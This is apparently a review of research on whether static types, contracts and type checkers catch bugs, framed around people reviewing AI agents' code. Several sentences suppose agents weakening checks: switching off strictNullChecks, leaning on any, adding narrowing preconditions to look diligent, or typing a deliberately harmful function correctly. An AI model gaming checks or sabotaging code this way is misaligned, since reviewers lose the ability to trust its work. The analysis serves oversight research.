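```typescript
function addNumbers(x: number, y: number) {
  return x + y;
}
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));
```

TypeScript now reports the last line, and so does Flow, Facebook's type checker for JavaScript.

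The experiment would be worthless without the condition in step 4, because an annotator could declare the sum of two numbers to be a boolean, and the checker would report an error whether or not the program had a bug. Gao and colleagues tried to meet the condition but could not be sure they had, because nobody had a fully annotated, correct version of each program to compare with.

The fix also shows the annotator where to look, so they don't have to reproduce the bug. Reproducing each one would have taken far too long, because old JavaScript projects are often hard to build and run. This approach works because gradual typing lets the annotator type the few lines around the bug, leave the rest of the program as `any` and ignore unrelated errors.

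### Sixty bugs in four hundred

Gao and colleagues drew 400 fixed bugs at random from JavaScript projects on GitHub. The bugs came from 398 projects with a median size of 1,736 lines, and the median fix changed six lines. One of the researchers assessed all 400, spending at most ten minutes on each. The 18 bugs still undecided were then assessed without a time limit. Flow 0.30 and TypeScript 2.0 each caught 60 bugs, 57 of which were the same, so together they caught 63.

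For a proportion p in a sample of n bugs, the usual approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here p is 60/400, or 0.15, so

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.0179, and 1.96 × 0.0179 ≈ 0.035.

The interval runs from 11.5% to 18.5%. It accounts for random variation in which bugs were sampled, but not for mistakes in judging them. When all three researchers assessed the same 80 bugs for both checkers, they agreed on 138 of 160 decisions. In 12 of the other 22, one researcher judged the bug detectable and another judged it undetectable.

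The totals also depended on how well the researchers knew the tools, and experts might have found more bugs. In an earlier write-up, *Case Study* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2016), TypeScript's total was 58. The TypeScript team then pointed out an import syntax and a compiler option that the researchers had overlooked, which added two bugs to the total.

Much of the benefit came from one compiler option, `strictNullChecks`, introduced in TypeScript 2.0. JavaScript represents a missing value as null or undefined, and before version 2.0 every TypeScript type included both. With the option on, a variable that may be missing needs a type such as `string | null`, and the program must handle the missing case before using the value as text. Of the 60 bugs, 22 were detectable in version 2.0 but not in version 1.8, so the older version would have caught 38, or 9.5%. More than a third of the catches therefore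 depend on a setting that an agent could switch off without changing any annotations.

Neither checker caught the other 337 bugs. In 186 of them, or 55%, the code failed to do what its specification required, in ways that fit no narrower category. Including wrong conditions and similar logical errors brings failures to implement the specification to 78%. The forgotten bank fee would be one of these failures. The next largest category was text with the wrong contents, such as a bad web address, which a plain string type can't distinguish from a good one.

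Catching a bug took an average of 1.7 tokens (words or symbols) of annotation and about four minutes of work in Flow, and 2.4 tokens and about five minutes in TypeScript. An engineering manager at Microsoft told the researchers that a change that cut checked-in bugs by 10% or more overnight would be "a no-brainer", unless it did something like double development time. Greg Wilson (2021), in a review also titled *To Type or Not to Type*, calls 15% high or low depending on your perspective, and points out that the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same time on unit tests would have found more bugs. Agents can write type annotations and tests with little effort, so for oversight it is more useful to compare how long people take to read them.

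### The same experiment in Python

In *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested mypy on 400 GitHub issues from 210 Python projects. They applied the consistency condition by counting an issue as caught only if mypy rejected the annotated buggy version and accepted the fixed version with the same annotations. Mypy caught 43 of the 400, or 10.75%. But 181 of the issues, though labelled as defects by the projects, were actually improvements or responses to changes in the surrounding environment. Of the 219 genuine faults, mypy caught 33, or 15%. The 15% figure is more comparable to the result of the JavaScript study, which had screened out such issues by hand.

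The two studies' results are less precise than their close agreement suggests. By the formula above, 33 in 219 gives an interval of about 10% to 20%, which is probably too narrow because the formula treats the bugs as independent. Of the 400 issues, 101 came from one project, Ansible, and bugs from the same project may resemble one another.

Missing values again accounted for the most catches, 14 of the 43. One came from a program that tracks the origins of brain-imaging files. The program looked up a file in a database and passed the result to a function that expected a dictionary, but the lookup returns None, Python's missing value, when it finds nothing. Once the annotator had declared that the lookup returns either a dictionary or None, mypy reported the call. Another seven bugs came from confusing text with raw bytes, a mistake that Khan and colleagues associate with Python 2. Python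 3 separates the two more clearly, so new code should contain fewer such bugs. mypy typically missed bugs whose fixes added or removed blocks of code or changed a value.

*The Power of Types* (Chen, Hernández López and colleagues, 2024) studies only bugs in which the programmer uses the wrong variable. If `withdraw` returned `balance - balance`, mypy would accept it, because the right and wrong variables are both whole numbers. A type checker can catch this kind of bug only when the wrong variable has an unsuitable type.

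Without annotations, Google's type checker pytype caught 4.95% of 2,343 real bugs of this kind. The researchers then annotated a sample of 200 buggy programs, and pytype caught 15% of the bugs and mypy 18%. On the same 200 programs without annotations, pytype caught only 1.5%, so annotations raised the number it caught from three to 30. The 4.95% figure is not the right baseline for this comparison because the sample differs from the full set. False alarms stayed rare, as the reported precision figures imply that pytype wrongly flagged three of 200 correct programs and mypy five.

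Another approach is to leave the code unannotated and build a checker that infers more. *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection for Python* (Oh and Oh, 2024) collected 68 type errors that developers had confirmed in 20 open-source projects. Four existing tools (mypy, Pyre, pytype and Pyright) together detected 16 of them, and Pyright alone detected 15. The paper's own tool, Pyinder, detected 34. It tracks several possible types where other tools fall back on Any, and it follows values through up to three levels of function calls.

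Pyinder's 50% detection rate is not directly comparable with the 15% figure, because every bug in this collection was a type error, whereas Gao's and Khan's samples included bugs of all kinds. Of the 68 errors, Pyinder missed 34, and 29 of those depended on outside libraries or input files that it could not access. The researchers designed Pyinder after studying these same 68 errors, so its performance on nine other projects is a fairer test. There it found 19 previously unknown errors, and the existing tools found 13.

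| Checker | Bugs | Annotations | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 400 JavaScript bugs of all kinds | added around the fix | 60 (15%) |
| TypeScript 2.0 | the same 400 | added around the fix | 60 (15%) |
| mypy | 219 Python faults of all kinds | added around the fix | 33 (15%) |
| pytype | 200 wrong-variable bugs in Python | none | 3 (1.5%) |
| pytype | the same 200 | throughout the function | 30 (15%) |
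| mypy | the same 200 | throughout the function | 36 (18%) |
| Four existing tools together | 68 known type errors in Python | none added | 16 (24%) |
| Pyinder | the same 68 | none added | 34 (50%) |

### What remains once types are in use

Bugs in projects that already use types show which kinds of bugs remain. *From Logic to Toolchains* (Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, 2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 popular TypeScript projects, roughly 40 from each. The largest category was tooling and configuration, with 172 bugs (27%), such as a settings file that leaves out source files the compiler needs. Misuse of libraries and other interfaces followed with 88 bugs (14%), then faults in the user interface with 76 (12%) and type errors with 75 (12%).

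The researchers say tooling, interface misuse and type errors make up nearly two-thirds of all the bugs, but their counts add up to 53%. Two projects had 72 of the 172 tooling bugs. Without those projects, the share of tooling bugs falls to 18%.

Type errors remain because programmers work around the checker. Tang and colleagues attribute many of them to unsafe casts, missing annotations and reliance on `any`. These workarounds evidently cause about one bug in eight, or at least a good part of that share, and an agent can use them too.

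The researchers also compare their results with an older study of JavaScript and conclude that static typing reduced type errors from about 33% of bugs to 12%. The comparison is weak because the two studies sorted bugs differently, and 33% is the largest share that the matching categories could account for. The older data also lacked project ages, so the researchers could not match projects by age, and web developers have since adopted frameworks and build tools that change which mistakes they can make.

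Shares can also mislead because one category's share rises when other categories shrink. If types prevented 15% of all bugs but no tooling faults, the tooling share would rise from 23% to 27% even though the number of tooling faults stayed the same. So the study can't establish that TypeScript made builds more fragile. It does indicate that someone supervising typed code should check the build settings, which type checkers mostly don't examine and which a reviewer who read only function signatures would never see.

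### From past bugs to agents' bugs

Gao and colleagues consider their 15% an underestimate, and Khan and colleagues call theirs a lower bound. Both studies used public bugs, which have usually passed tests and review. Many type errors crash the program the first time the faulty line runs, so a developer fixes them before anyone else sees the code.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a type checker would catch 31 of every 100 mistakes, and that tests and review remove 80% of those 31 but only half of the other 69. About 6 type-detectable mistakes and 35 others would then survive as public bugs. The checker would catch only 15% of these public bugs, compared with 31% of the original mistakes.

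But the filter may have been weaker than this. The JavaScript sample came from all of GitHub and includes a 32-line personal project with one contributor. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 40% of client-side JavaScript projects had no tests.

Whether the effect matters also depends on which other checks a team keeps. If it keeps testing and reviewing agents' code, it needs a type checker for the bugs those checks miss, so public bugs are the right sample. If it stops reading the code, the type checker also has to catch the bugs reviewers used to find. This is easier to measure with agents than it was with people. Gao and colleagues note that observing private bugs would have required a specially instrumented editor, but a team can log every version of a file that an agent saves. It could then run the type checker and the tests separately on each version, and have people review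 a sample, to see which faults each method catches alone.

Hindsight, by contrast, raises the estimate. In the brain-imaging example, mypy reports the bug only because the annotator declared that the lookup may return None. The original programmer had apparently overlooked that possibility and might have declared that the lookup always returns a dictionary, in which case mypy would have accepted the code. Annotations in real projects do contain such mistakes; Oh and Oh found one that had been wrong for four years, since its project adopted mypy.

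Gao and colleagues reply that knowing the location of the bug is less of an advantage than it seems. Changes that introduce bugs are usually small, with a median of 10 lines in their sample, and in a thoroughly typed project most of the other annotations would already exist. But most Python projects are not thoroughly typed. *PyTy* (2024) cites a count of about 50 annotations per 1,000 lines of code, and notes that Pyre, like mypy, skips functions without annotations.

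The wrong-variable study avoids part of this problem. The researchers annotated every variable and function used in the corrected program before putting the bug back, so they did not stop at the first annotation that triggered an error. Type checking still caught 15% to 18% of the bugs, though the researchers could see the correct program while annotating and tested only one kind of bug.

A blind replay would measure the rest by having annotators, whether people or agents, annotate the whole buggy file without seeing the bug report or the fix. If 40 of Gao's 60 bugs still triggered an error, hindsight would account for a third of the original figure. The experiment should also count every other warning, because in practice nobody knows in advance which one matters. Pyinder raised 37,285 alarms on its benchmark programs. In a sample of 269, Oh and Oh confirmed six as real errors and 106 as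 false alarms, but could not classify the rest without the developers.

Even an accurate estimate for human bugs might not apply to agents, which may make a different mix of mistakes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a classification of 333 bugs in Python code from older models such as Codex and CodeGen. The ten patterns in that classification include misread instructions and code that follows the prompt's wording too closely, and a type checker would miss many such bugs. But those models are several generations old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to those of today's agents.

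Greater skill may not change the proportion of bugs that are type errors. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in experience between developers who introduced type-related bugs and those who introduced other bugs. But they measured experience by past commits and reviews in the same project, so their finding is weak evidence about language models.

How agents use a checker probably matters more. If an agent reruns the checker until its code passes, the checker may catch many mistakes along the way, but any bugs left in the delivered code would be ones it can't find with those annotations.

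The direct test is to replay bugs that agents introduced. The AIDev dataset, which *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes, collects agents' commits and pull requests from GitHub in 2025. Researchers could trace each change to its later fix, restore the agent's version and run the same four steps, then do the same for human bugs from the same projects and months. Because this replay starts from fixes, they would have to allow for faults that nobody has fixed or even noticed. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites one study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced issues found by automated code analysis were still present in the latest version of the repositories. In another study, by Rahman and Shihab, people changed agents' code less often than human code, but when they did, they were more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs.

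### Why 15% of bugs is not 15% of harm

All of these percentages count every bug equally, so a wrong label in a hobby project counts as much as a fault that loses customers' money. Suppose 99 bugs take an hour each to fix and one takes 900 hours, and a type checker catches 15 of the 100. The checker saves 914 of the 999 hours of repair work, or 91%, if the 900-hour bug is among those 15, but only 15 hours, or 1.5%, if it is not.

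The replays don't show whether type checkers catch a larger or smaller share of the bugs that reach users than of bugs in general. Gao and colleagues estimate that seven of their 63 detectable bugs had reached users in a release, but they give no such figure for the 337 undetectable ones.

Type checkers may prevent a smaller share of the harm than of the bugs. A missing value often crashes the program at once, so people notice it, whereas banking software that fails to charge a fee can lose money for months without an error message. But type checkers also catch some silent errors, such as a program producing "10020" instead of 120. The replays also cover ordinary mistakes, not deliberate ones. An agent that inserted a harmful function on purpose would have every reason to make the types correct.

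To estimate harm, researchers would need to work out how much damage each replayed bug did, using incident reports, security advisories or the hours spent on repair. They would also need a different sample, because if one bug in 1,000 causes a disaster, a random draw of 400 has about a 67% chance of containing none.

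## Comparisons of projects and programmers with and without static types

Replaying old bugs estimates what a checker could have caught in code that people wrote without one. It can't show whether teams that use types end up with better software, because types also change how people write, search and test their code. Researchers have studied this overall effect in two ways. Some compare existing projects. This covers real software, but the people who choose a typed language may differ from those who don't. Others assign programmers to a language or a compiler, which isolates the type system but limits the work to what a volunteer can finish in a few hours or days.

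### The dispute over 729 GitHub projects

The best-known comparison of projects is *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (2014), by Baishakhi Ray and colleagues. They collected 729 popular projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million commits (saved changes). A commit counted as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, reanalysed the data and set out the original model:

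log(expected bug fixes) = β₀ + β₁ log(commits) + β₂ log(age) + β₃ log(size) + β₄ log(developers) + β(language)

The last term measures how far a language differs from the average after adjusting for the project's commits, age, size and developers. A coefficient of β multiplies the expected number of fixes by e^β. C++ had a coefficient of 0.23, which means 26% more fixes than average, and Haskell had −0.23, which means 21% fewer. TypeScript had the lowest coefficient, −0.43, which means 35% fewer. Eleven of the 17 languages differed significantly from the average.

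Many readers took this as evidence that static types prevent bugs. Berger and colleagues looked at how later papers cited the results and found 26 whose wording implied that languages caused the difference, and four that described only an association.

The TypeScript result was the first to be discarded, because files ending in ".ts" can also hold translations of a program's menus and messages. The earliest "TypeScript" commit in the data dated from 2003, nine years before the language's release, and only 16 of the 41 projects labelled as TypeScript contained any. The 2014 paper's three leading examples of TypeScript projects were Bitcoin, its offshoot litecoin and the file-sharing program qBittorrent. Ray and colleagues corrected the error themselves in a 2017 version of the paper, where TypeScript's coefficient became +0.15 and was no longer significant.

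The bug-fix labels were also unreliable. Ten professional developers reviewed 400 commits for Berger and colleagues and judged that 36% of the supposed fixes were not fixes and that 11% of the other commits were fixes. The keyword search had matched "fix" inside "infix" and in a commit that only replaced tabs with spaces. Another problem was statistical, since 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of producing at least one false positive.

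After correcting for all this, Berger and colleagues found a significant association for only four languages. C++ had 17% more fixes than average, Ruby 8% fewer, Haskell 11% fewer and Clojure 14% fewer. Even for C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, the ranges the model predicts for individual projects largely overlap.

Some of that shrinkage comes from the correction itself. Suppose the keyword search labels 40 of every 100 commits as fixes in one language and 30 in another. With the error rates above, the estimated true numbers are 0.64 × 40 + 0.11 × 60 ≈ 32 and 0.64 × 30 + 0.11 × 70 ≈ 27, so the first language's excess falls from 33% to 20%. The correction is right only if labelling errors are equally common everywhere, but Berger and colleagues found a PHP project in which 80% of the supposed fixes were false and another project in which only 10% were.

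In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied that they had only ever reported a weak association. Their 2017 abstract had warned that it might reflect something else, such as the kind of person who likes strict functional languages. They also argued that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, was too conservative. By their count, the reanalysis confirmed the results for seven of the nine languages that were statistically significant in the 2017 version. Seven do remain significant at the 5% level under a milder correction, before any allowance for mislabelled commits.

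Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) replied in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* that they had raised 20 problems and the original researchers had contested only four. The four surviving languages also don't fit any theory about types, since Haskell is statically typed and Clojure and Ruby are not. Berger and colleagues don't believe that scraping GitHub can answer the question.

Despite the tone of their dispute, both sides say the effects are small and may not exist. In the original analysis, the choice of language explained less than 1% of the variation in bug fixes. The dataset is too noisy to show whether static types prevent bugs.

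### 604 JavaScript and TypeScript applications

Comparing JavaScript with TypeScript isolates the effect of types better, because the languages differ mainly in their types. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022), which shares its title with the JavaScript bug replay, compared 299 JavaScript and 305 TypeScript applications on GitHub, totalling over 16 million lines of code. In the TypeScript applications, programmers wrote the type `any` about once per 100 lines on average.

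| Measure | JavaScript (mean) | TypeScript (mean) | Correlation with use of any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells per 1,000 lines | 25.5 | 13.4 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | 322 | 90 | 0.19 |
| Bug fixes as a share of commits | 12.6% | 20.6% | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Days to resolve a bug | 31.9 | 33.0 | 0.17 |

Bogner and Merkel found that TypeScript projects had fewer code smells (patterns that an automated tool treats as signs of poor design) and lower cognitive complexity (the same tool's score for how hard code is to follow) than JavaScript projects. The TypeScript projects did no better on the two bug measures, and a markedly higher share of their commits were bug fixes. Bogner and Merkel tested only whether this share was lower for TypeScript, but their published test statistic implies that it was higher by more than six standard errors, which is too large a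 difference to attribute to sampling error.

If types prevented 15% of public bugs, as the replay estimated, and changed nothing else, the share of fixes would fall from 12.6% to about 11%. Instead, the share was eight percentage points higher with TypeScript. Most of that gap must come from something other than the type checker, and this other factor could easily hide an effect of the expected size. The comparison therefore doesn't show that TypeScript causes bugs, or even that the replay's estimate was wrong.

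Bogner and Merkel suggest that TypeScript teams may take on harder problems or document their fixes more thoroughly, though neither explanation fully convinces them. The second has some support, since the TypeScript projects had nearly three times as many recorded issues. Recording habits also affect the measure directly, because the researchers found fixes by searching commit messages for "bug" and "fix". In a manual check of 500 hits, only 6% were wrong. They did not check how many fixes the search missed, and this may differ between the JavaScript and TypeScript communities.

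The correlations with `any` are weak. A rank correlation of 0.26 means that a project's rank for `any` accounts for about 7% of the variation in its rank for code smells, and the two may be correlated because teams in a hurry produce more of both. The count of `any` also leaves out parameters with no annotation, which can be just as unchecked. Bogner and Merkel conclude that developers need not avoid `any` at all costs. That may be fair advice for people who know their own code, but a reviewer who relies on signatures loses information about types when they contain `any`, and a count of bug fixes doesn't measure that loss.

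### Rust in Android

The most favourable field evidence comes from comparing two languages that both have static types. Rust's borrow checker prevents memory errors by restricting which parts of a program may use each piece of memory and for how long. The main way to lift some of these restrictions is to put code in a block marked "unsafe".

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One case is very little evidence, but the usual 95% interval for a count of one extends only to 5.6. At that upper limit, the density would be 1.1 per million lines, about 900 times lower than in C and C++.

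The age of the code is a more serious concern, because the C and C++ figure is historical and people have had far longer to search that code for flaws. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, shows that Rust code does contain undiscovered flaws. A Microsoft team used AI agents to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, including some that code with no unsafe blocks could trigger. But even if engineers had found only one in 100 of the vulnerabilities in Android's Rust, the density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.

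About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C++, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that they contain far fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply inside the blocks and because reviewers examine them more closely. An escape hatch is evidently less dangerous when it is easy to see and confined to a small area, and TypeScript's `any` is neither.

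Across the whole platform, The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. But Rust's designers built its type system specifically to provide memory safety, and other languages achieve much of it with run-time checks. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), which examines bugs found by fuzzing (running programs on masses of generated inputs), reports the lowest vulnerability rates for Python and Rust and the highest for Java. Python is dynamically typed and Java is statically typed, so the ranking offers little support for static types in general.

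Google also found that, among medium and large changes, its developers rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google compared only its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so differences between teams affect the results less.

The Rust and C++ changes still involve different tasks. Teams decide where to use Rust, and a change to a new, self-contained component may be easier to review and less likely to break anything than a change to old C++ that much of the system depends on. Skill also matters. Rust's review times improved sharply relative to C++ between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's growing expertise. A fairer test would compare new components written in each language during the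 same year.

Even at face value, the saving in review time lets a reviewer who spends 25% less time on each change cover only a third more changes. That helps, but it is far too little if agents multiply the amount of code by ten.

### Experiments with programmers

Controlled experiments avoid the problem that different programmers choose different languages, but for a long time there were few of them. *Evidence for the benefits of strong typing* (2014), a sceptical review, describes one from the era of batch processing, when programmers submitted jobs to a shared computer and waited. Programmers made slightly fewer errors in the typed language, but the effect was about half that of which language they used first, and tiny compared with the differences between individuals. According to the review, nobody ran a similar experiment for another 20 years.

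*A Controlled Experiment to Assess the Benefits of Procedure Argument Type Checking* (Prechelt and Tichy, 1998) tested only the checking of function inputs, by comparing two versions of C. The older version, K&R C, lets a program pass the number 3 to a function that expects text. The ANSI C compiler checks each call against the function's declared inputs and rejects mismatches like this one. Forty programmers, most of them doctoral students, each wrote one program in each version, both using Motif, a complicated library for building windows and menus. The finished ANSI C programs contained significantly fewer mistakes in calls to the library. Once the participants had some familiarity with Motif, they also worked faster with the checks on.

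Stefan Hanenberg's 2010 experiment pointed the other way. Hanenberg designed a new language, Purity, in typed and untyped versions, and had 49 undergraduates use one or the other to write a parser, a program that works out the structure of a piece of text. *An experiment about static and dynamic type systems* (Wadler, 2011) reports that 25 students used the untyped version and 24 the typed one, with 27 hours each. The untyped group took an average of 5.2 hours to finish the first component, a scanner that splits the text into words and symbols.

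In Hanenberg's experiment, the group without static types was significantly faster than the typed group, and the finished parsers did not differ significantly in quality, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2012). Hanenberg had expected the opposite. Wadler, who has spent much of his career on type systems, still welcomed the experiment and wrote that language design needs more like it.

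The later experiments were kinder to types. Kleinschmager, Hanenberg and colleagues (2012) gave 36 people nine tasks, and each person worked with both Java and Groovy, used as its dynamically typed counterpart. Bogner and Merkel summarise the results:

- Static types saved time on four of the five tasks that involved unfamiliar code with no documentation beyond the source.
- They saved time on both tasks that involved fixing type errors.
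- They made no difference to fixing semantic errors, where the program runs but does the wrong thing.

In a related experiment, 27 people did five tasks with a library that was new to them, again with only its source code as a guide. Those with static types were faster on three tasks and slower on two. *Type Systems And Programmers* (2015), a student thesis that compared typed and untyped versions of a library in the language Dart, was inconclusive.

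The split between Hanenberg's parser and the later tasks makes sense if types mainly carry information from one programmer to another. Students writing a scanner from scratch already know what their own functions expect. Annotations tell them nothing new, and the tests quickly expose any slip. Somebody using another person's library has to find out what each function needs. Take these two declarations of the same function:

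```typescript
function transfer(source, target, amount)

function transfer(source: Account, target: Iban, amount: Cents): Receipt
```

To call the first function, a programmer has to read its body, and perhaps the functions it calls, to learn whether "target" is an account object or an account number. In the second, one line shows which it is and names the type to look up next. The Motif experiment also fits this explanation, since its participants used a large library they hadn't written.

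When Hanenberg's group later added written documentation, the advantage of static typing grew, which suggests that types do more than stand in for missing documentation. The advantage may have grown because the type names give readers something precise to look for in the text.

Editors also use types for code completion, suggesting what to write next, so the benefit might come from these suggestions. Fischer and Hanenberg (2015) separated the effects of types and code completion by assigning programmers to TypeScript or JavaScript, with completion on or off, in Microsoft's Visual Studio. TypeScript had a large positive effect, while code completion had a marginal one that only approached statistical significance. This is encouraging for reviewers, who often read changes on a web page without code completion.

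All of these experiments are small, and many participants were students. They mostly measure how long a small exercise took, which is a poor guide to what happens in a system that a team maintains for years.

### From writing code to reviewing an agent's code

A person who reviews an agent's code has a different job from the people in these experiments. The agent spends the time writing annotations, so Hanenberg's result for the scanner matters much less to the reviewer. But the reviewer has to read a lot of unfamiliar code with little reliable documentation, which is similar to the library tasks, where types helped most.

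Static types made no difference for semantic errors in Kleinschmager's experiment. This result is less promising, because most faults that remain after an agent has run the type checker are semantic. The participants knew that an error existed and had to fix it, whereas a reviewer has to notice it first, so the reviewer's task is, if anything, harder.

*What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (Matsakis, 2026) describes much the same division from practice. Matsakis, a longtime designer of Rust, argues that its type system keeps agents on track in ways that tests don't. But he also reports investigating a bizarre failure and finding that the agent had completely missed the logic he was trying to express. This is one expert's opinion, and he has an obvious stake in Rust.

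The types in the experiments were also more reliable than an agent's may be, because the researchers supplied libraries with accurate signatures. An agent may declare an amount as Cents but assign it a value in euros, and the checker will accept this if both are plain numbers underneath. A clear signature could then make a reviewer less likely to read the function body that contains the mistake. None of these experiments tested for this effect, and Google's review times don't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

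TypeScript makes a direct test fairly easy, because deleting a program's types leaves its behaviour unchanged. Researchers could take code written by agents and plant faults that the type checker accepts. They would then give some reviewers the typed version, others the same code without types, and a third group a version with misleading types, and record the time taken and the faults found. This experiment would need more people than the earlier ones had. If reviewers found 50% of the faults without types and 60% with them, it would need about 385 independent judgments of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

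## Studies of contracts and refinement types in use

Those experiments compared ordinary types with no types. Researchers have studied stronger annotations less, partly because few people write them. *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (Ferdowsi, 2023) points out that researchers long judged advanced type systems mainly by what experts, usually the systems' own creators, could express in them. The best evidence on the benefits of stronger annotations comes from Eiffel, whose programmers have written contracts for decades.

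### One library, two sets of contracts

In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012), Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues took 21 classes from EiffelBase, a library of lists, tables, trees and similar structures that had been in use for more than 20 years. The classes already had ordinary contracts. Without changing the code, the researchers wrote much stronger postconditions and class invariants (conditions that every object of a class must satisfy between operations). A testing tool then called the library's functions with random inputs and reported a failure whenever the code broke a contract.

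The function merge_right inserts one list into another just after a cursor. These are its original postcondition and the strong one:

```eiffel
-- ordinary
ensure
  count = old count + old other.count
  index = old index

-- strong
modify sequence
ensure
  sequence = old (sequence.front (index) + other.sequence
                  + sequence.tail (index + 1))
```

The ordinary contract requires the merged list to have the right number of items and the cursor to stay where it was. The strong contract requires the merged list to contain the items up to the cursor, then the other list, then the remaining items, and its "modify" line forbids changes to anything else. If the cursor is before the first item, merging the letters of "un" into "fold" should give "unfold", but the library produced "funold". The ordinary contract accepts any list of six items, including "funold", while the strong contract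 accepts only "unfold".

The researchers kept nearly all the original preconditions, because these determine which calls count as valid tests. They tested each class in 30 sessions of 80 minutes with each set of contracts, which took 1,680 hours and produced nearly 87 million test cases.

| Result | Ordinary contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Faults traced to the code | 48 | 103 |
| Faults found with this set only | 7 | 62 |
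| Wrong contracts exposed | 15 | 0 |
| Violations that broke a postcondition | 11% | 42% |
| Contract tokens per 100 tokens of code | 20 | 46 |

Eiffel's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct faults as bugs to fix, so the strong contracts were not simply too strict. Eleven of the faults violated checks that a tool had generated from short annotations such as "modify". Programmers rarely write such checks by hand, because listing everything that a function must leave unchanged is tedious.

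Writing the strong contracts took one person about a month, plus a week of trial runs to correct them. Polikarpova and colleagues estimate that this effort found about four faults per person-day, counting all 103 faults. Counting only the 62 that the ordinary contracts missed, and taking the five weeks as 25 working days, the rate is about 2.5 per day, which is still little effort per fault for a library this old.

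Data structures suit the method unusually well because they have exact mathematical models. A list can be modelled as a sequence, for example, but Galois found no comparable model for PDF. The researchers accept that other kinds of program might be harder. They were also using a method they had designed themselves, but in a smaller trial a bachelor's student learned it in eight hours and spent about 50 more specifying nine classes of a C# library. Testing then found nine faults, which the library's developers never assessed.

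The researchers also had to guess what the old code was meant to do. They weakened a new contract if it forbade behaviour that the comments, existing contracts and general knowledge did not clearly forbid. That is sensible for a library whose users may depend on its quirks, but for code newly written by an agent, the same policy could make the agent's mistakes part of the specification.

### How people change their contracts

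Judging whether agents weaken contracts unusually often requires knowing how often people do. In *Contracts in Practice*, Estler, Furia and colleagues (2012) followed 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java through 7,756 revisions. They chose projects that use contracts, which most software does not. In 14 of the 21, at least 35% of public functions had a precondition or postcondition on average.

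Most of these contracts were simple. In the C# projects, 80% to 96% of preconditions included a check that a value was not missing. Conditions about every item in a collection, such as a list being sorted, almost never appeared in preconditions or postconditions.

Programmers usually left a function's contract unchanged when they changed its body. The test result that Estler and colleagues report implies that this was the more common pattern in all 21 projects. If agents behave the same way, a reviewer who looks only at changed contracts will have fairly few to check.

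The researchers counted an added clause as strengthening and a removed clause as weakening. Clause counts are a rough measure, though when the researchers checked 277 changes by hand, only 11 were misclassified. Strengthening was more common than weakening, but the effects were small, and the researchers want more data before drawing a firm conclusion.

Estler and colleagues also count an added precondition clause as strengthening, although a narrower precondition weakens the contract as a whole, as in the version of withdraw that allowed only an amount of 0. An agent that keeps adding preconditions may look diligent while its code has to handle fewer and fewer cases. The human baseline therefore has to count preconditions and postconditions separately.

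The counts also don't show whether programmers removed a clause because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient. These programmers were unusual in that many of them supported formal specification, and their contracts ran during testing, so an outdated contract soon caused a visible error. Even so, in three projects the share of functions and classes with contracts fell as the code grew. The researchers suggest that "specification fatigue" may have contributed, though they think any effect is small.

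For ordinary types, *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (2026) cites Di Grazia and Pradel's study of 1.4 million annotation changes in 9,655 popular Python projects, which found that programmers were increasingly adopting type hints. As far as anyone has measured, the human baseline is that people who use annotations mostly leave them unchanged or add more.

### Tracing an error to a wrong annotation

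Annotations can be wrong, as 15 of EiffelBase's contracts were. Volunteers write type declarations for thousands of untyped JavaScript libraries, and researchers have catalogued many mistakes in these declarations. A program that relies on a mistaken declaration may fail far from the mistake. Blame is supposed to help programmers find the mistake by identifying the border where a value failed to match its type.

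Testing this on people would take a huge number of debugging sessions, so Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues (2021), in *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types*, simulated a "rational programmer", an algorithm that does only what the error messages suggest:

1. Run the program until it stops with an error.
2. Find the untyped component that the error message identifies.
3. Add types to that component.
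4. Stop if the type checker now reports a conflict, because that conflict is the source of the problem. Otherwise, start again.

The search fails if a message identifies no untyped component to work on. In some 72,000 scenarios, each with a planted mistake, the researchers compared three approaches: Natural, which checks whole types; Transient, which checks their outermost shape; and Erasure, which deletes the types, as TypeScript does. Natural blame was only marginally more useful than Transient blame, and neither was far better than Erasure, which leaves the programmer with just the ordinary error message.

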